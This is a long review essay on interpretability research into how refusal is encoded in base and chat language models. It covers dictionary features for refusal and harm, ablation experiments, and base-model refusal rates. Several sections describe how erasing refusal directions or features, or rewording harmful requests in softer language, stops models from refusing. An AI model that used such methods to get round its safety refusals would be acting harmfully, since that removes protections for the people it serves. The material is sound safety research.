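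The target was always the chat model's refusal direction, computed from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions at the last token before the reply. The researchers compared it with each reconstruction in three ways:

- Cosine similarity compares only the directions and ignores length. It is 0 if the two are at right angles.
- Relative error is the squared error as a share of the direction's squared length, so a reconstruction that is too short also scores worse.
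- The number of features needed measures sparsity. The researchers took the $k$ features with the largest weights in the direction, chose new weights that fit the true direction as closely as possible, and recorded how the relative error fell as $k$ grew.

If the reconstruction has the length that minimizes the error, the relative error is $1 - \cos^2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity between the reconstruction and the original direction. A cosine similarity of 0.9 therefore leaves 19% of the direction's squared length unexplained.

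On conversations, the two dictionaries for the chat model differed moderately on the usual measures. The one trained on chat text explained 81% of the variance and recovered 96% of the loss, while the one trained on web text explained 75% and recovered 95%. The gap was much larger on the refusal direction, where the web-text dictionary needed more than 32 features to achieve a better fit than a single feature from the chat-text dictionary.

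Both dictionaries in that comparison came from the chat model, so it shows the effect of the training text but not whether a base dictionary works. In the crossed comparison, the training text mattered more than the model for capturing the chat model's refusal direction. A base-model dictionary trained on conversations reconstructed the direction more faithfully than a chat-model dictionary trained on web text, and one of its features was closer to the direction than any feature in the other dictionary.

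Arditi and colleagues found that harmful prompts move activations towards the refusal direction in base models as well as chat models. A base dictionary trained on conversations would therefore have examples of that direction to learn from.

The evidence comes from one very small model and one dictionary of each kind. Dictionaries trained from different random starting weights can differ a lot, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on the size of the gap.

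### "End of a harmful request" and "mention of harm"

The features with the largest weights show what each of the two chat-model dictionaries learned. A positive weight means the feature is more active on harmful instructions.

| Training text | Weight | Where the feature is active |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | +1.55 | template tokens at the end of a harmful request, before a refusal |
| Conversations | +0.92 | the same, often for sexual requests |
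| Conversations | −0.79 | template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web text | +1.18 | template tokens, often at the end of a reply |
| Web text | +0.99 | newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The features from the chat-text dictionary explain the refusal direction clearly. Two mark the end of a request the model is about to refuse, and one marks the end of a request it will answer. The web-text dictionary has a similar feature for harmless instructions, but its two positive features have no obvious connection with refusal.

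Its closest match to the refusal direction is a different feature that is active on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers interpret it as a broad feature for mentions of harm, while the best match in the chat-text dictionary looks more like a refusal feature. Only a refusal feature would distinguish a request for a bomb recipe from a news report about a bombing.

To check that these features affect behaviour, the researchers erased each feature's direction from every token and layer while the chat model answered 100 harmful instructions. Erasing the chat-text feature stopped more refusals than erasing the web-text feature, and slightly more than erasing the refusal direction itself. They didn't measure how much other damage this did, and such a small model's answers are often not very competent.

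The difference probably arises because harmful instructions are rare on the web. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and training favours those that remove the most error over the whole text. Suppose mentions of harm occur at one token in 10,000 and the end of a harmful request at one in 10 million. Even if the feature for harmful requests removed five times as much error each time it was active, the feature for mentions of harm would remove 200 times as much in total. In 400 million tokens, the rarer feature would be active only about 40 times. Putting Pile documents into a chat template doesn't help much, because the template tokens then follow recipes and code far more often than harmful requests.

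If this explanation is right, a much larger dictionary might learn the rarer feature even from web text. The post suggests testing this on Gemma Scope's largest dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Choosing better text takes less compute than enlarging the dictionary. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed the refusal direction better than the Pile dictionary, which was trained on four times as much text.

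### The missing part in Gemma 2 2B

Most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on the base model's activations on web text. One of the post's researchers first noticed the problem in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where the refusal direction was spread over many features.

Yeo and colleagues later measured how faithfully Gemma Scope reconstructs the refusal direction in the chat version of that model. The reconstruction's cosine similarity with the direction was 0.86 using the original base dictionaries and 0.98 using their chat-adapted versions. They describe the second figure as slightly better, which understates the difference. By the formula above, even when the reconstruction is scaled to the best possible length, it misses 26% of the direction's squared length with the base dictionaries and 4% with the adapted ones.

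A cosine of 0.86 is still high, since two random directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The base dictionary clearly captures most of what separates harmful from harmless requests. But the refusal direction probably mixes harm with refusal, and the missing part could be mostly refusal.

If the refusal direction consisted of exactly two perpendicular parts, 0.86 of "harmful content" and 0.51 of "declining", a dictionary that expressed all of the first part and none of the second would score 0.86. This is the worst case, and the missing 0.51 could instead be small amounts of many components. Yeo and colleagues suppressed refusals with features from the base dictionary, so it must have some features that influence refusal.

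The chat template tokens, where Arditi's method measures the refusal direction, are a likely source of the error. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features become much less active without these tokens. Gemma Scope's base dictionaries were trained on ordinary documents without a chat template, so their training included few activations like those at the end of a user's turn.

The missing part could be a new direction that chat tuning added and that no base feature matches. Or the base dictionary could have a suitable feature whose encoder gives it too low a value in the chat model, like the "declining" feature that fell below its threshold in the earlier example. In that case, the concept would have persisted, but the dictionary would be measuring it inaccurately.

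Refitting the feature values could separate these explanations. A researcher would keep the base dictionary's directions, ignore its encoder, and search for the few features whose weighted sum best matches the refusal direction. If a sum of about ten features reached a cosine similarity of 0.98, the encoder was the problem. The search must limit the number of features because a dictionary with tens of thousands of directions can reproduce almost any vector if it uses enough of them. Yeo and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

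Their further training also changed the model and the text at the same time, so it's unclear which contributed more to the improvement from 0.86 to 0.98. The results from Qwen1.5 0.5B suggest that it was mainly the text.

### A different kind of refusal in Qwen3 1.7B

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses a dictionary from the Qwen3 1.7B base model to decompose a refusal direction in the chat version. "Refusal" here means declining to answer a factual question, not declining a harmful request. The model answered 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema and refused 147, all of them about events after its training data ended. Nearly all the refusals open with "As of my knowledge cutoff". The paper leaves open whether this direction is the same as the one for refusing harmful requests.

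The paper also finds the direction differently, using a linear classifier instead of a difference between means. The classifier separates refusals from wrong answers at the last layer, and the directions from the two methods have a cosine of only 0.46. The paper reports another cosine, 0.72, but that is between whole activations and their reconstructions, so it isn't comparable to Gemma's 0.86.

The base dictionary splits the direction into several features for tone and wording:

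| Feature | Active on refusals | Active on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Opening word "As" | 100% | 49% |
| Formal language ("hereby", "respectfully") | 97% | 40% |
| Hedging about the present moment | 82% | 12% |

An apology feature is also active on 97% of the refusals, although the model never opens with an apology. One of the three rankings used to find these features comes from passing the direction itself through the encoder, which Mayne and colleagues warn against. The "As" feature also ranks in the top eight by the other two methods, so its selection doesn't depend on that ranking.

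This feature has a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction, but adding enough of it before the reply made the model open with a refusal phrase on all 30 questions it had previously answered wrongly. This took about half the strength needed with the full direction. Only about 30% of the replies went on to refuse, and the rest gave an answer. A feature can therefore control how a refusal begins while making up very little of the direction, so its cosine alone is not enough to judge its effect.

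How far this applies to harmful requests depends on how similar safety refusals are to refusals of questions the model can't answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two using 213 matched sets of prompts. Each set contained a question the model couldn't answer, a request it should decline for safety, and an acceptable version of each. In six chat models, including two versions of Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where it was highest.

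A classifier trained on safety refusals classified 80–86% of the knowledge cases correctly, but one trained on knowledge refusals got only 58–63% of the safety cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues found that the differences between the two kinds emerge mainly in the upper layers. The Qwen3 result comes from the last layer and concerns knowledge refusals, the kind that generalises less well. It shows that a base dictionary can have features for the wording of a refusal, but it is weak evidence about whether such a dictionary can express a decision to decline a dangerous request.

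### Whether there is a single refusal direction

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute the test's assumption that a chat model has one refusal direction to reconstruct. They computed separate directions for 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. In the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6, and some were almost at right angles. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for the categories about missing information or abilities.

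Adding any of the directions to the model had much the same effect on how often it refused. At the strength reported for Gemma, each of the 11 made the model refuse 92–100% of harmful prompts and 93–100% of harmless ones. Differences between directions are hard to see when the model refuses nearly everything, but Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The style of refusal did vary, with some directions producing moral objections and others a statement that the model isn't human or a short expression of confusion.

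On a pool of harmful prompts that Gemma normally refused, erasing the direction for any one of the 11 categories stopped at most 14% of refusals. Erasing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 stopped 81%. The 81% result is good evidence that the category directions share a large component, which supports a weaker form of the single-direction account. The paper also reports that refusals on safety prompts fall sharply when the main safety direction is erased, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% it gives for that direction in Gemma.

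Joad and colleagues use dictionaries trained on chat models to explain the pattern. They find a small core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus a longer list of features specific to particular topics and styles. Reconstructions from the main refusal features had cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97 with the 11 directions. These figures don't measure how well a base dictionary would reconstruct the same directions.

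However, they do complicate the conclusion about training text. Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries were trained on web documents in a chat template, the combination that did badly in Qwen1.5 0.5B. Yet for each category, adding the average direction of ten features from these dictionaries raised Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts from 50% to between 71% and 100%. Evidently, a dictionary trained on web text can still contain usable refusal features. The larger model or the different type of dictionary may have helped.

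If refusal has a shared core and many variations, a dictionary that needs several features to express it hasn't necessarily failed. A direction averaged over requests about bomb recipes, fraud and harassment should contain a component for each. But this doesn't explain the gap between the two dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B. Both had the same target direction, and one feature from the chat-text dictionary fitted it about as well as 32 from the web-text dictionary.

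The objection weakens the 0.86 figure for Gemma 2 2B more, because that figure describes a direction averaged over one set of prompts. The base dictionary could reconstruct the direction for violent requests almost perfectly and the direction for unqualified medical advice much less well, and the average wouldn't show the difference. Repeating the measurement for each category would show which refusals the base dictionary can express. Comparing the errors across categories would show whether it misses the part their refusal directions share or only some of the variations.

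## What happens when harm and refusal features are changed inside chat models

A base dictionary could express the refusal direction well even if the chat model didn't use the dictionary's individual features. Some features may correlate with refusals without causing them. For example, if harmful test prompts begin with a command such as "write" or "explain" more often than harmless ones, a feature for commands will be more active on the harmful prompts even if it has no effect on the decision to refuse.

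### What an intervention adds to a correlation

To find out whether a feature contributes to a refusal, researchers change its value while the model is running and watch how the reply changes. If feature $i$ has the value $f_i$ and the direction $d_i$, changing its value to $f_i'$ turns the activation $x$ into

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i$$

and the remaining layers continue from $x'$. If refusals become rarer when the value goes down and more common when it goes up, the feature's direction has a causal role in the chat model. For a base-dictionary feature, this is half of the third sense of persistence described earlier. The other half is that the feature has the same effect in the base model, which takes a separate experiment.

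A large enough change to any activation will disrupt a model, and a model that produces gibberish won't refuse requests. Researchers therefore need to compare the intervention with changes to other features, check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, and judge replies reliably. Yeo and colleagues found that searching replies for stock refusal phrases missed many failures and that one popular safety classifier often flagged nonsense as unsafe. They chose a stricter classifier, which checks whether the reply does what the harmful request asked for.

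### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B using Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar public collection of dictionaries learned from base Llama. They kept only features whose directions are close to the refusal direction, then estimated how much each one contributed to the first word of the reply, since refusals usually open with "I". Lowering the selected features made both models answer requests they normally decline, and raising them made both refuse harmless instructions. Gemma's accuracy on school maths problems fell only from 62.2% to 60.1%, so the intervention hadn't simply broken the model. Llama's maths accuracy didn't fall, but its accuracy on science questions dropped by about 4 points.

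The next experiment compared seven categories of harmful request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven of the selected features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category. Lowering these shared features reduced refusals more than lowering the category-specific ones, even on requests from the category those features came from. In Llama, lowering only the category-specific features had little effect. Yeo and colleagues therefore treat the shared features as refusal features and the others as harm features.

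They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. If the refusal features have activity $A$ normally and $A'$ after the intervention, the suppression rate is

$$\frac{A - A'}{A}$$

| Measure | Features lowered | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features | harm | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Suppression of refusal features | random | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Drop in probability of opening with "I" | harm | 0.71 | 0.37 |
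| Drop in probability of opening with "I" | random | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Lowering the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity. The random set may not be a demanding comparison, even though it was 100 times larger than the set of harm features. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and multiplying zero leaves it at zero, so the random set may change the activation less than a few harm features do.

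Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, show this problem in the chat version of Gemma 2 27B, where removing a large random set of features changed the activations less than a tenth as much as removing the same number of refusal-related ones. Another of their results supports the comparison. In Gemma 2 9B, removing random features barely affected refusal, even though those features clearly mattered to the model, since removing them lowered maths accuracy from 70% to 38%.

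A second difficulty is that Yeo and colleagues chose the harm features, like the refusal features, for their closeness to the refusal direction. If a harm feature points partly along that direction, lowering it immediately removes some of the direction from the residual stream. Refusal features in later layers then get lower scores even if the model doesn't use harmfulness to decide whether to refuse. Yeo and colleagues changed the features at every token, so their figures combine the effect of this overlap with any real influence of harm on refusal. Lowering the harm features only on the words of the request would separate the two, because the effect would then have to travel through attention to reach the end of the prompt.

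Evidence from another model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, points to the same order of events. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the model's features influence one another. They found evidence that fine-tuning builds a general feature for harmful requests out of features for specific kinds of harm learned in pretraining. Such a feature would appear in all seven of the categories Yeo and colleagues use, so they would label it a refusal feature even if it represented harm.

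### Harm on the words, refusal on the template

Where the features are active helps distinguish harm features from refusal features. The harm features are active on template tokens, but they also tend to respond to matching words in the request, as when a feature for risky behaviour responds to "overdosing". The refusal features peak on the template tokens that close the user's turn.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a similar division without a dictionary, in chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template that follows. To separate harmfulness from refusal, they examined mistakes, where a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model answered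 resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, they resembled harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern.

Zhao and colleagues also separated harm from refusal by adding each direction to harmless prompts and asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harm direction moved the answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". Both directions can make a model refuse an ordinary request, but they pushed the answer to this question in opposite ways, so they can't be the same signal at different strengths. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

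The same question would be a good test of the shared features in Gemma and Llama. If raising one of these features made the model answer that a harmless prompt could cause harm, that feature would be a general harm feature and not a refusal feature.

Zhao and colleagues also report that harm directions vary more across categories of harm than refusal directions do, which fits the division into specific and shared features. Joad and colleagues found more variation among refusal directions, but not all of their categories concerned safety.

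Several other experiments suggest that chat models make or store much of the decision to refuse at the template tokens:

- *Refusal mechanisms*, an early set of experiments on Llama 2 7B chat, copied an activation at one closing template token into a request for a pie recipe. The model refused, and its refusal still mentioned the pie.
- Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that safety decisions in chat models rely too heavily on information gathered in the template.
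- *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that activations at the tokens introducing the assistant's turn separate harmful from harmless content in chat models from several families, including Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Inserted partway through a reply, these tokens separate the two better the longer the reply has become.

Removing the closing template tokens also makes refusals less common. In the three models Zhao and colleagues tested, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 96–100% to 59–85%. Yeo and colleagues also saw a fall, but attributed it to the unfamiliar format, which can make a chat model behave strangely for reasons unrelated to refusal. They instead relied on the drop in the refusal features' activity as evidence.

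*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the next-token probabilities of base and chat models on harmful requests and found that most of the difference was in the first few tokens of the reply. It makes sense, then, for a refusal feature to appear at the closing template tokens, because they are the last tokens the model processes before it generates an opening such as "I cannot".

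### What a base feature means at a template token

A base model can learn little or nothing from ordinary documents about what the template tokens are for, and the labels of base-dictionary features also come from such documents. For the refusal features, Yeo and colleagues show passages that urge readers to "proceed with extreme caution" or leave a job to specialists. These features are active on the warning itself in a document, but in the chat model they are active at the end of a request for something dangerous, before anyone has written a warning.

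One interpretation is that chat tuning changed the feature's function from representing cautious text to helping determine whether the model answers, which would be a case of feature drift.

The other interpretation is that the feature's meaning has not changed. Predicting the next token requires a model to prepare for upcoming text, so the base model may already have activated the feature just before a warning. The end of a dangerous request would then be another place where a warning is likely to follow. Researchers could distinguish the two interpretations by checking whether the feature activates before warnings in ordinary documents, and whether it activates at the template tokens when the base model reads the same request. Galichin and colleagues make comparisons of the second kind.

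The activity could also be partly an artefact of an encoder trained on few or no template tokens. The interventions had an effect, so the model does use the feature's direction. But they don't show that the encoder measures the feature's strength correctly at those tokens.

The features on content words are easier to interpret. A base model is trained on many documents that contain "overdosing", so a feature that responds to the word in a chat request is doing what it did on those documents. Harm representations also seem hard to change. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on a small number of examples to accept harmful requests, the models began to comply, but the harm signal at the last instruction token hardly changed. The training that turns a base model into a chat model is much longer, so this result doesn't show that harm features survive it.

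### Detecting harm and predicting refusal

Yeo and colleagues compared harmful prompts in innocent-sounding language with plain versions of the same requests. When a model answered the disguised version but refused the plain one, its refusal features were 73% less active on the disguised version in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama. The harm features fell by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so Llama seems to have still represented most of the harm in the requests it answered. In Gemma, most of the fall in the harm features came from the template tokens, and the softer wording may also have removed words that those features respond to.

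The researchers then trained two probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. One used whole activations, and the other used only the refusal features. Both learned to separate plainly worded harmful prompts from harmless ones. The researchers tested both on new plainly worded harmful prompts and on disguised harmful prompts that the model had answered.

| Model | Input to the probe | Plain | Disguised | Average accuracy |
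|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | whole activations | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B | refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | whole activations | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The refusal features score best in both models, but Yeo and colleagues counted "harmless" as the correct answer for the disguised prompts, because the model had treated them as harmless. The score of 0.03 for Llama therefore means that the probe labeled 97% of the disguised harmful requests harmful, as a safety filter should. However, the probe may not have detected anything, since a probe that labeled every prompt harmful would score 1 and 0, and the random control for Llama scored 0.99 and 0.01.

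The result supports the name "refusal features", because these features predict whether the model will refuse better than a probe on the whole activation does. For the same reason, they would be poor at detecting harmful requests, since they show little activity when the model fails to refuse one.

### Which concept leads to the refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Their refusal score $s$ is the amount of the refusal direction in a middle layer at the last template token. For a much earlier layer, they calculated the gradient $g$, which gives the change in $s$ for a small change in the earlier activation. The influence of a feature with direction $d_i$ is then approximately

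$$g \cdot d_i$$

summed over the tokens of the prompt. Unlike a search for directions close to the refusal direction, this can find a feature that points somewhere else entirely but leads later layers to produce a refusal.

In one experiment, researchers used three harmless prompts that Gemma normally answers. They strengthened some of the highest-scoring features from a Gemma Scope dictionary for the base model, but only while Gemma was processing the prompt.

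| Prompt | Feature strengthened | Reason the model gave for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging someone | sexual content | it won't produce sexually explicit material |
| A lab experiment on a new bacterium | infectious disease | the pathogen could be dangerous |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | scams | scamming people is illegal and harmful |

Adding the refusal direction itself to the last prompt had a less clear effect. The model declined to explain how to get paid, then conceded that charging for a service is legitimate. The features with the most negative scores for the hugging prompt were associated with friendly behavior, such as social gestures and farewells.

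The refusal score rose much more when the researchers strengthened the top features than when they strengthened random ones. This is better evidence that the model reads the prompt as harmful and refuses for that reason than the reasons given in the table. A reader of the post pointed out that chat models often seem to refuse first and make up a justification afterwards. The strengthened concept is also still present in the prompt's activations when the model writes its explanation, so the model could mention scams even if scams weren't why it refused.

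This is still some of the most direct evidence that harm features persist. The features are named for what they respond to in ordinary text, and their effects in the chat model matched those names. Chat tuning seems to have kept the concept of a scam and connected it to refusing. However, the original version of the study took two weeks. Lee and colleagues chose the early layer arbitrarily and wrote the three prompts to be close to the border between answering and refusing. The method may find much less on prompts further from that border.

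### Preselection and misleading labels

The interventions by Yeo and colleagues were likely to affect refusal, whatever the features meant. The average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.23 for the refusal features and 0.19 for the harm features. These numbers look small, but the closest of 65,000 random directions in Gemma's space would reach only about 0.09. They also add up. Seven features at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.23, combine into a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is about

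$$\sqrt{7} \times 0.23 \approx 0.61$$

Lowering all seven features therefore removes a good part of the refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues had already shown that erasing that direction stops refusals. The differences between the selected features, such as the stronger effect of the shared ones, are more informative than the finding that these features matter. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that preselecting features makes their results depend on the quality of the refusal direction. Preselection could easily have left out a base feature that contributes to refusal less directly.

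The researchers did this because, when they ranked Gemma's features by estimated effect alone, the top ones often concerned creativity or programming syntax. That ranking measures only the effect on the first word of the reply, which many things besides refusal can change.

Some labels remain puzzling even after preselection. One of Llama's refusal features is labelled "references to advertising and promotional content". Perhaps it responds to the disclaimers that accompany advertisements, or the automatic labelling system may have described the topic of the passages that activate it and missed what they had in common. Lee and colleagues found a similar case in Gemma, where a feature labelled as protests and law enforcement was most active on words about death. A researcher who searched the labels for "refusal" or "harm" could also miss the advertising feature and choose one with a more fitting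 label but no effect.

A feature with a fitting label can affect refusal without controlling it on its own. Luo and colleagues removed the most refusal-related features in Gemma 2 9B one at a time, and even the most effective one rarely changed the outcome. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* also looks for sets of features, and interactions within them, in the two models that Yeo and colleagues used.

Luo and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about Gemma 2 2B. When they removed large sets of features from its chat version, one automatic judge classified many answers as harmful, but a second, stricter judge classified very few of them as doing what the request asked. The model also became much worse at maths. This objection applies less to the results from Yeo and colleagues, who changed far fewer features, used the stricter kind of judge from the start and saw little loss in maths.

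### Refusal in English and Japanese

A feature's apparent meaning can also depend on the language of the prompt. One small, informal study tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on harmful prompts translated into Japanese, Dutch and Spanish. A feature that predicted refusal in English predicted the opposite in Japanese. The coefficients, which give the direction and strength of the relationship, were +0.98 in English and −0.79 in Japanese. Many other features associated with refusal in English had a weaker association or none in the other languages.

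If this is right, some "refusal features" may go with refusals only in English. But the evidence is weak. The English result had a p-value of 0.014, and the dictionary had about 16,000 features. Even if none were related to refusal, testing them all would have produced about 230 results at least that strong by chance. The real number would be lower because the study skipped features that never varied. Still, features picked for a strong result in English will tend to look weaker in other languages, even if they don't depend on language.

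The refusal labels may also be wrong. An AI judge assigned them from the first 30 tokens of each reply, and one commenter suggested that Japanese replies may open with a polite preamble before refusing. The study also measured correlations without changing any features. Raising the same feature on matched English and Japanese prompts and judging the complete replies would show whether its effect on refusal reverses between the two languages.

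## Refusal in base models before safety tuning

If chat tuning works by connecting existing concepts to refusal, the base model must already have those concepts. It is unsurprising that base models have harm features, but less obvious that they can refuse. Arditi and colleagues described refusal as a behaviour that models develop only during fine-tuning, which was the common view at the time. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested this view by giving harmful requests to base models.

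### How often base models refuse

They used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and three pairs of models: Qwen1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, each with a chat version (Vicuna 7B for LLaMA 1). A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry". These are the average refusal rates:

| Models | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
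|---|---|---|
| Base | 48% | 3% |
| Chat | 90% | 3% |

A base model that wrote "I can't" at random would refuse harmless and harmful requests equally often. The refusal rate is lower for harmless requests, so something about the harmful ones makes a refusal more likely.

Base models may refuse harmful requests more often at least partly because those requests are harder to answer. A base model continues a dialogue in a plausible way, and most people asked how to build a bomb would have to admit that they don't know. The study did not include a set of difficult but harmless requests, which would have controlled for this.

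The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. Qwen's base model handled the chat template well, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense. Kissane and colleagues therefore changed the template slightly for Gemma, adding colons and calling the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model". The new label could affect the refusal rate, since a character called an assistant is more likely to refuse to help with a crime than one called an accomplice.

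The largest effect of this kind appeared in Pythia 12B, an older base model that one of the researchers tested after publication. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only the labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with Vicuna's standard introduction, which describes a helpful and polite assistant but doesn't mention refusing requests, the rate rose to 100%. Kissane and colleagues advise against reading much into the exact figures.

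Scoring replies by their opening phrase causes errors in both directions. It misses refusals in unusual words, which are more likely from a base model, and it counts replies that apologise and then comply. The phrase list in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes "I don't", so "I don't know how to do that" would count as a refusal. Kissane and colleagues also checked replies by hand. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase-based scoring less reliable for models that write out their reasoning before answering, so the problem isn't limited to base models.

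### From the chat model to the base model

A base model and its chat version could refuse for different reasons, so Kissane and colleagues also compared the mechanisms. They computed a refusal direction in each model from 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then used both directions to change the base model's behavior. Adding a direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, but also made them refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, erasing the direction almost eliminated the base model's own refusals.

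The erasure result is the stronger of the two, because a vector that pushes the output towards "I cannot" might cause refusals even in a model that never normally uses it. If erasing the direction makes refusals disappear, the model was already using it. In these two pairs, the direction that governs refusal in the chat model also governs it in the base model, and tuning seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

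LLaMA 1 7B was different. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals. With the base model's direction, many were what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it can't understand or carry out the request. Erasing a refusal direction didn't stop the base model's refusals. In Vicuna, only erasing the chat direction, not the base direction, stopped them.

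Tuning may have built a largely new mechanism in this case. But LLaMA 1's replies were often poor in general, and its refusals may come from several directions. Failing to erase them with one direction therefore doesn't prove that the two models have nothing in common.

### From the base model to the chat model

Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model depends on transfer from base to chat. Du and colleagues tested this transfer by computing refusal directions in base models and using them to change the chat versions. The table shows how often the chat models refused.

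| Chat model | Test | Unchanged | With the chat direction | With the base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | erase, harmful requests | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | erase, harmful requests | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | erase, harmful requests | 85% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | add, harmless requests | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | add, harmless requests | 2% | 75% | 9% |
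| Qwen1.5 0.5B | add, harmless requests | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base direction transfers poorly to chat models. The base direction clearly failed for Gemma and Llama, but their conclusion is too strong for Qwen, where erasing the base direction stopped most refusals. In contrast, a direction for whether a statement is true, which they computed in a similar way, worked about equally well in Llama's base and chat models.

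The failure could still come from how the base direction was measured. A base model refuses only some harmful requests, so the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests may reflect harm more than refusal. The chat model refuses almost all of them, which gives a cleaner measurement of a mechanism that both models might share. This would explain why Gemma's chat direction works in the base model but its base direction doesn't work in the chat model.

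The token position where the direction is measured may also matter. In Llama, the best base direction came from the fourth-last token of the prompt, at or near the end of the request, and the best chat direction came from the last template token. Zhao and colleagues found mainly harm represented at the first position and refusal at the second. The very low cosine similarity that Du and colleagues report between Llama's base and chat directions could therefore partly reflect the difference between harm and refusal. Qwen, the pair with the best transfer, used the same template for both models, which also suggests that position matters.

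Adding the base direction may also have had weak results because the direction was too short. Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length, while Kissane and colleagues adjusted the strength. A short base direction would have little effect in a chat model even if it pointed the right way. But erasing a direction doesn't depend on its length, so length can't explain why Gemma still refused 87% of harmful requests after the base direction was erased. Base features for refusal may well cover only part of what the chat model uses.

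### Starting a refusal and continuing one

Base models are much better at continuing a refusal than at starting one. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* gives 330 harmful instructions to two base models and has GPT-4 judge the replies. It then repeats the test with the first words of each reply already written.

| Base model | Harmful replies, no fixed opening | Opening "I apologize" | Opening "I apologize, but I cannot" |
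|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 1.0% |

A base model does not need to recognize harm to finish a sentence that begins "I apologize, but I cannot", and it would probably do the same after a request for a cake recipe. The result shows that the base model has learned the language of refusal, and the gap between 48% and 3% suggests a partial link between that language and harmful requests.

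These experiments show that a model can have a mechanism for refusal before safety tuning without using it reliably. The base model of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, but adding its own refusal direction raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 59%. Safety tuning could achieve a lot just by making the existing mechanism activate more often.

### Whether "base" means untouched by alignment

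A reader of *Base LLMs refuse too* asked whether Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 were really base models. Both were trained on text gathered after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when chatbot refusals began to spread across the web. If a base model learned to refuse from ChatGPT's replies, safety tuning that model would reuse the results of ChatGPT's safety tuning. Kissane and colleagues accepted this as a limitation.

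Base models may also learn to refuse from sources other than copied transcripts. Qwen's developers have mixed instruction data into pretraining, and Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to remove unsafe material. Filtering could make a model more likely to refuse even without adding any refusals, because removing passages in which someone answers a dangerous question makes refusals a larger share of the remaining text.

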